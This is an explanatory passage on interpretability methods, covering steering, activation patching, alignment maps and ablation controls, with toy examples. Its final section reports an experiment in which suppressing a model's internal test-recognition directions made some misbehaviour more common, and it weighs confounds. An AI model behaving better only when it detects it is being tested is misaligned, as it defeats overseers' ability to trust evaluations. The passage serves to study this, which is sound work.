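A common way to steer from B to A is to add the difference between their average states, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network now outputs A, as intended, but only unit 3 is active. The experiment appears to confirm that the network uses the added direction to recognise A, although it never recognises A through unit 3.

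Such a patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a signal from elsewhere was normally too weak to change the answer, but together with the activity in unit 3 it could produce a third answer, C. Testing the patch without that signal would not have revealed this effect.

To keep patched states closer to normal ones, Grant and colleagues penalised the alignment map for moving states away from the average normal state with the same variable values. In a simulated task, this reduced the distance between the patched and normal distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. The resulting maps also worked better on new classes. The researchers warn that the penalty lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't remove it.

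A state can also look normal and still be misleading. The patched state (0, 1) would be normal if the network had also processed plural subjects of no particular gender, such as "the keys", but it would still be abnormal for a sentence about one man to produce it. Checking how far the patched state lies from all normal states would then not reveal the problem.

### Checking that the network uses a feature

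Successful control shows that a direction is sufficient to change the output. A researcher also needs evidence that the network's ordinary behaviour depends on that direction, which is why Sutter and colleagues removed the supposed carry coordinates. But ablation can mislead when a feature mixes used and unused directions. Removing the diagonal part from the masculine state (−2, −1) leaves (−0.5, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. The diagonal looks necessary because it includes the number neuron. Patching the gender and number neurons separately is more informative. Swapping only the gender neuron gives (2, −1), and swapping only the number neuron leaves the state at (−2, −1), so neither swap changes the verb.

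Random controls show how much of an effect any similar disturbance would have. The controls were random pairs of coordinates for addition and random positions in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment. For a learned map, random directions are too easy a comparison, because the map was trained to have its effect. A fairer control is the same kind of map trained on a hypothesis known to be false, such as that gender determines number. If that map succeeds about as well, the original result is little evidence for the real hypothesis.

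Testing a map on new inputs can show that it depends on the particular states it was trained on. If the number neuron were −3 for singular subjects in other sentences, the gender patch would give (0, −1) and the verb would stay singular. In Grant and colleagues' simulations, maps that pushed states further from normal during training did worse on classes left out of training. New inputs should include new contexts as well as more examples of the same kind, although nobody can test every context.

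Restricting the map limits how much of the algorithm it can compute itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), an earlier paper by Denis Sutter and others, showed that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough map can align any network with any algorithm. An internal state usually contains enough information to recover the whole input, so a flexible enough map can compute the carry from the digits. A high score would then reflect the map's computation instead of the network's.

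Networks may represent some variables in ways that simple maps can't capture, so failing to find a variable with a rotation doesn't show that it is absent. This gives researchers a reason to try more flexible maps, but the other checks become more important as the maps become more flexible.

### A model's sense of being tested

Developers have used steering to investigate whether a model behaves better in safety tests than in ordinary use because it recognises that it is being tested. If the model recognises nearly every test, developers can't tell from test records alone whether recognition affects its behaviour, because there are too few unrecognised tests for comparison.

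Anthropic described such an experiment in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks released with the model. Its researchers identified internal directions associated with recognising that a situation was artificial, then suppressed them while testing the model's behaviour. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, which suggests that part of the model's good behaviour in those tests depended on this recognition.

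The intervention may have been fat-handed. A direction that responds to artificial situations may also respond to suspicious requests in general, so suppressing it could make the model less suspicious. The model might then misbehave more even if it had never treated tests differently. Steering with the same strength in random directions would show whether any comparable disturbance makes the model behave worse, but it wouldn't rule out this explanation. One way to test it is to suppress the same directions in suspicious but clearly real situations and see whether behaviour worsens there too.

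If behaviour had not changed, that would not have shown that the model acts the same when nobody is testing it, because the model might also detect tests through other directions that the researchers did not alter.
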